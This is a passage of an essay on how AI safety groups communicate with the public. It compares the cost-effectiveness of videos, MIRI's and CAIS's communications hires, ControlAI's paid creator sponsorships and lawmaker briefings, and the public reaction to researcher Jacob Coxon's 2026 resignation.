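The weights can also reverse a ranking. Michaël Trazzi, who posts interview clips on TikTok, pointed out that the published estimate of the clips' viewing time was about ten times too low. His figure of 4.15 million minutes, at a cost of $26,000, gives 160 minutes per dollar, five times the original estimate for Miles. But Abramovitch had given the clips a combined weight of 0.1, which reduces them to 16 weighted minutes per dollar and puts Miles about 24 times ahead. Trazzi's own weights came to about 1, which would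 leave the clips at about 160.

Not every position depends on the weights. Rational Animations came eighth both before and after weighting, because it had spent about $4.4 million.

The weight of 12 for Miles's audience came from an informal survey. Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people, mostly at social gatherings in the San Francisco area, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. This is a decent reason to weight his audience highly if the aim is to recruit researchers. A campaign looking for voters would need different weights, and Abramovitch and Chen encourage people to use their own.

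Counting minutes is also flawed because watching isn't the goal. The commenter Michael Dickens suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first, so he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first and Miles came seventh. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone acts on a video of a minute or less.

A video by the channel Siliconversations that was entirely about emailing politicians led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations, a much larger channel, got far more views but fewer emails. Trazzi thought Siliconversations got more emails because it asked for them relentlessly, while other videos leave a link in the description.

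Since 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory has run survey experiments measuring the share of people who change their view on whether AI is an existential risk after seeing an article or video. Its founder reported an average lasting rate of 22% and a total of about 1.8 million people converted, which would mean about eight million people saw the material. The total is doubtful because it rests mostly on newspapers' circulation figures, which the founder thinks may be too high, and because people probably read an article more carefully for a survey than they normally would. The 22% is more useful, though changing your view is a much smaller step than writing to a politician.

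### Whether a professional wrote it

No published study seems to have tested whether professionally written messages about AI risk do better than researchers' own. The American message test included no messages written by researchers for comparison. The video channels differ in subject, length, age and budget as well as in who makes them, so comparing their costs can't show how much professional skill adds.

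Commercial communicators run randomised tests. Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026), in *Persuasion with Precision*, a report from the consultancy Teneo, used one to find out which arguments about AI shift attitudes. Their research included a survey of 2,004 British adults. But evidence that an argument works doesn't show that professional communicators put it better than a researcher would have.

The case for hiring people who can run tests is stronger. Trippenbach and colleagues expected their conclusion to surprise readers in AI safety, because warnings of mortal danger had moved those readers to act. If they are right, groups need to test their messages on people outside AI safety, whoever writes them.

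A direct test of professional writing would be fairly simple. Several researchers and several copywriters would each write a message from the same facts, and an experimenter would show each participant one message, always under the same speaker's name. Each side would need several writers because otherwise the experiment would only compare two individuals. If about a quarter of people signed a petition, as in the British trial, 800 readers per side would usually be enough to detect a difference of about six percentage points, or somewhat more if individual writers varied a lot. Recruiting participants needn't cost much, since Nadel's proposal on Manifund budgeted only $13,175 for it, for experiments in two countries. The experimenter should also check what readers understood, because the copywriters might win more signatures but leave people with a less accurate idea of the danger.

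## What happened when each approach was tried

Nobody has run an experiment comparing professional communicators with other people who communicate about AI safety, so the next best evidence is what happened when groups and individuals tried each approach. They also differed in budget, timing and aims, which makes comparisons between them rough.

### MIRI hires writers

In early 2024, MIRI announced that it would try to convince policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its communications team had two people at the time, one of whom had done most of the work alone since 2014. Howe writes in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the team had hired a communications generalist and two writers by the end of April. One of the writers was Howe, who had just left a nineteen-year teaching career. MIRI was therefore testing the effect of making communication someone's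 full-time job, which isn't quite the same as hiring people with a background in communications.

The new writers and the senior staff soon disagreed about readers. The senior staff had spent years watching MIRI's arguments be misunderstood by clever people, especially those in their own circles, and they knew the usual mistakes in detail. The writers had taught difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences, some of whom would struggle with any technical argument. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. By spring, the team's manager, Gretta Duleba, had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything.

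Both groups may have been right about the readers they knew. If so, MIRI hadn't decided whom it was writing for, a problem the 31-interview study found in many organisations. MIRI did notice the problem, and its staff resolved some of their differences at a retreat in August and tried to settle others by testing. One writer experimented with services for rapid message testing, and Duleba held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI. At the end of the year the team had some new hypotheses about its audiences but still needed to test them.

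The team missed its 2024 launch dates for a new website. Trouble with web developers and changes of strategy caused some of the delay, but Howe thought the text was the biggest difficulty. The team made many false starts in trying to write approachably while meeting MIRI's standards of honesty.

MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode*, also by Howe, lists these unusually strict standards. Staff may not use euphemisms, arguments they know to be weak, or language meant to please a crowd. They also may not ask for more than MIRI thinks is necessary as a bargaining tactic. If MIRI calls for an international halt that might last decades, it must believe that nothing less will do, rather than hope to settle for a compromise regulation. Staff must also avoid phrases that might remind readers of party politics.

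Howe found the resulting output disappointing and said so publicly. Nobody had forbidden engaging prose, but the team worried that readers used to marketing might assume a charming text was selling them something and look for hidden motives. This concern is about what readers have learned to expect, whereas Salamon objected to PR because of what it does to the speaker. The concern may be correct, but it is a guess about an audience, and MIRI could have tested it by showing strangers a plain version and a lively version of the same page.

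When MIRI posted an end-of-year update on the EA Forum, one reader complained that it contained barely any details of what the institute had done. A member of the communications team agreed and said that much of the year had gone into "revving up", including hiring, moving to a larger office and working on long projects that the team would announce later. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, only part of it on communications. Howe wrote that in 2025 the team planned to err instead toward speaking in time, even when it wasn't fully happy with the wording.

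Other parts of the work went better. MIRI's technical governance team, which researches how a halt could work, started asking the writers to help finish its papers. Howe reports good results, and the two teams now start working together earlier. Two of the communications staff also ran a press office, which arranged media appearances and put MIRI's spokespeople in touch with documentary makers.

The press office couldn't produce more people to interview, though. In 2023 the media wanted more MIRI spokespeople than the institute could supply, and especially wanted Yudkowsky. Demand fell somewhat in 2024, but Howe still described the spokesperson role as "especially tough" to fill. A press officer can be very useful to a group that already has willing and capable speakers, but MIRI was short of them, and hiring writers did little to change that.

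One of the long projects was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. It's hard to say how much the new team contributed to this, because Yudkowsky and Soares were already MIRI's best-known researchers and a commercial publisher was selling the book. Sales figures also don't measure how many readers changed their minds or did anything afterwards.

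### A journalist at the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried a more direct version of the professional approach by hiring John Sherman to speak to the public. Its May 2025 press release, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, described him as a Peabody Award-winning journalist and media strategist. His job was to make AI risk a "kitchen-table conversation" across the country.

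He was gone within weeks, after the clips about burning down AI labs. He said he was describing a reasonable public reaction. That may well be true, but the explanation takes a sentence or two, and people sharing a clip can leave it out.

This is awkward for the usual argument for using professionals, who are supposed to be good at knowing what not to say. But Sherman's background was in journalism and video production. A producer can be excellent at choosing what to keep of other people's words without having practised being a spokesperson, who has to assume that someone hostile will edit theirs the same way.

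One hire that went wrong is weak evidence about journalists in general, since a researcher with a podcast could have said the same thing and caused the same trouble. The more useful lesson is that when a candidate has spoken in public for years, an employer can listen to the recordings before announcing the hire, as opponents will certainly do afterwards.

### Paying creators

ControlAI used professionals in an easier way, by paying people who already had an audience. The videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and the first months of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many. An episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

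Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained the strategy by saying that there is a "massive awareness gap" and that much of the public gets its information from creators. The numbers support his point about reach but are almost no evidence about skill, because hardly anyone would have seen an equally good video on ControlAI's own channel. ControlAI was mostly paying for access to an audience that somebody else had spent years building.

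Whether this was good value depends on the fee and on what viewers did next. View counts are a poor guide to what viewers do, as the emails prompted by Siliconversations showed. A group that pays a creator should probably negotiate what the creator asks viewers to do at least as hard as it negotiates the script.

Sponsorship also raises Leicht's worry again about support that looks manufactured. People trust a creator partly because they think the creator chose the subject. If they find out later that an advocacy group paid, they may discount the message, and perhaps the next few too. Clearly disclosing the sponsorship at the start of the video avoids this, though it may reduce the trust that the group was paying for.

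Any results from the Frame Fellowship and the Berkeley bootcamp will take longer to appear, since both train people who will go on making videos. Views during an eight-week programme would be a misleading measure of success, because a participant who arrives with a large following will get many views whatever the programme teaches. It would be better to check a year later which participants still cover AI, how accurate their videos are, and whether their viewers do anything in response.

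### Researchers who speak for themselves

Some researchers have spoken to the public without much help. Jan Kulveit, a Czech alignment researcher, wrote in a 2023 LessWrong post that he had discussed AI risk in Czech newspapers, on public radio and national television, and on popular podcasts. He thought Czech was a good language to experiment in because, although it limited how much good he could do, a misunderstanding was unlikely to spread beyond the country. His impression was that the Czech debate had turned out slightly more sensible and better informed than the English one.

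That is encouraging, but it's one participant's opinion of the debate. The Czech debate might have been calmer anyway, because the companies building the most powerful systems, and most of the people arguing over them, were elsewhere. Kulveit's experience suggests that a researcher can appear on national television in a small country without doing obvious harm, though an interview on American television during an election year would be a different situation.

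ControlAI's briefings for lawmakers are a larger trial of plain speaking. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This fits Alfour's claim that politicians will respond once somebody tells them about the danger. Their public support is a better measure than view counts because they can be held to it later.

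Signing still commits a parliamentarian to fairly little, as commenters on Alfour's post pointed out. Parliamentarians back many campaigns, and none of these had to vote against a party whip or an important employer in their constituency. Those who agreed to a meeting may also have already been more worried about AI. ControlAI doesn't seem to have sent a lobbyist to half of the meetings and a researcher to the other half, so the signatures don't show whether lobbyists or researchers would have collected more.

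### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most widely seen of these messages came from a little-known researcher. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and more than 150 million by the day after that. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* described his rise from obscurity to prominence as happening overnight.

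More senior or better-credentialed people had said much the same as Coxon at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). One of them was Jan Leike, whose post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, another safety researcher, reached about 1 million when he left Anthropic in February 2026, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's personal blog. Coxon, Leike and Sharma were all researchers announcing their own resignations, so being a researcher can't explain why Coxon reached so many more people.

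Fortune mostly credited the political moment. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, similarly thought Coxon had "stumbled into" a powder keg without knowing what would follow. paddo gave more weight to Coxon's colleagues. After earlier resignations, people still at the companies had mostly kept quiet. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%.

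These explanations are compatible, and it's hard to tell how much each contributed. A post is more newsworthy when colleagues publicly agree with it, but colleagues are also more likely to comment on a post that many people are already reading.

Coxon had an advantage that no publicist could have given him. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic before any of his equity vested, so he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" its valuation. This answers the suspicion that insiders' warnings are marketing. His expertise was less of an advantage. paddo pointed out that he had been at Anthropic for only a few months and had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and not on safety. Most of the public probably didn't know or care about the difference.

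A campaigner would have given the thread's readers something to do. Forlini (2026), a reporter who covers AI for Fortune, complained that Coxon had left out the most essential question, which was what people are supposed to do about the danger. His sixth post did suggest that the solution might need costly steps such as a temporary ban on making models more capable, but only governments and companies can take such steps, so a worried reader had nothing to sign or send.

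This may have been a large missed opportunity. The Siliconversations video led to roughly one email to a politician for every 40 views. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. A view on X can mean only that someone scrolled past the post, so the same rate would be unrealistic to expect, but even a thousandth of it would have produced about 4,200 emails.

Powerful people responded to the thread. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but in an essay published the day before, he had argued for pacing AI development without halting the training of new models. Senator Ted Cruz called the thread "scary as hell". Sanders was drafting a bill for a pause, but he had started before Coxon resigned. After five days, the thread had changed what people were talking about, but it was too early to say whether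 it would affect any law.

It is also unclear how far Coxon acted alone. According to paddo, sceptics found that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared. In paddo's view, this was an ordinary press embargo, in which a reporter gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. Arranging an embargo takes some knowledge of how the press works, but not necessarily a publicist.

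On 24 September, the technology and politics publication Pirate Wires reported, citing unnamed sources, that DEY., a PR firm with many prominent AI safety clients, had been booking Coxon's interviews. It also reported that Coxon had insisted he wasn't working with any third-party organisation. One source claimed that the firm had booked Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement.

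Anonymous sources are weak evidence for a claim like this. Even if they are right that the firm booked interviews, that is a press officer's normal work, and it wouldn't mean that the firm wrote the thread or had a part in the decision to resign. Coxon could also have taken on help after he said he had none. If Soares was booked in advance, that would matter more, because it would mean that some people had prepared for the moment Lambert thought Coxon had stumbled into.

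If the report is accurate, a researcher supplied the words and the credibility while professionals handled the press, which is one of the four positions on how to divide the work. There would be nothing improper about that arrangement, but denying it would be a mistake, because much of Coxon's appeal was that he seemed to have nobody behind him. If he had simply said that a firm was booking his interviews, his opponents would have had very little to report.
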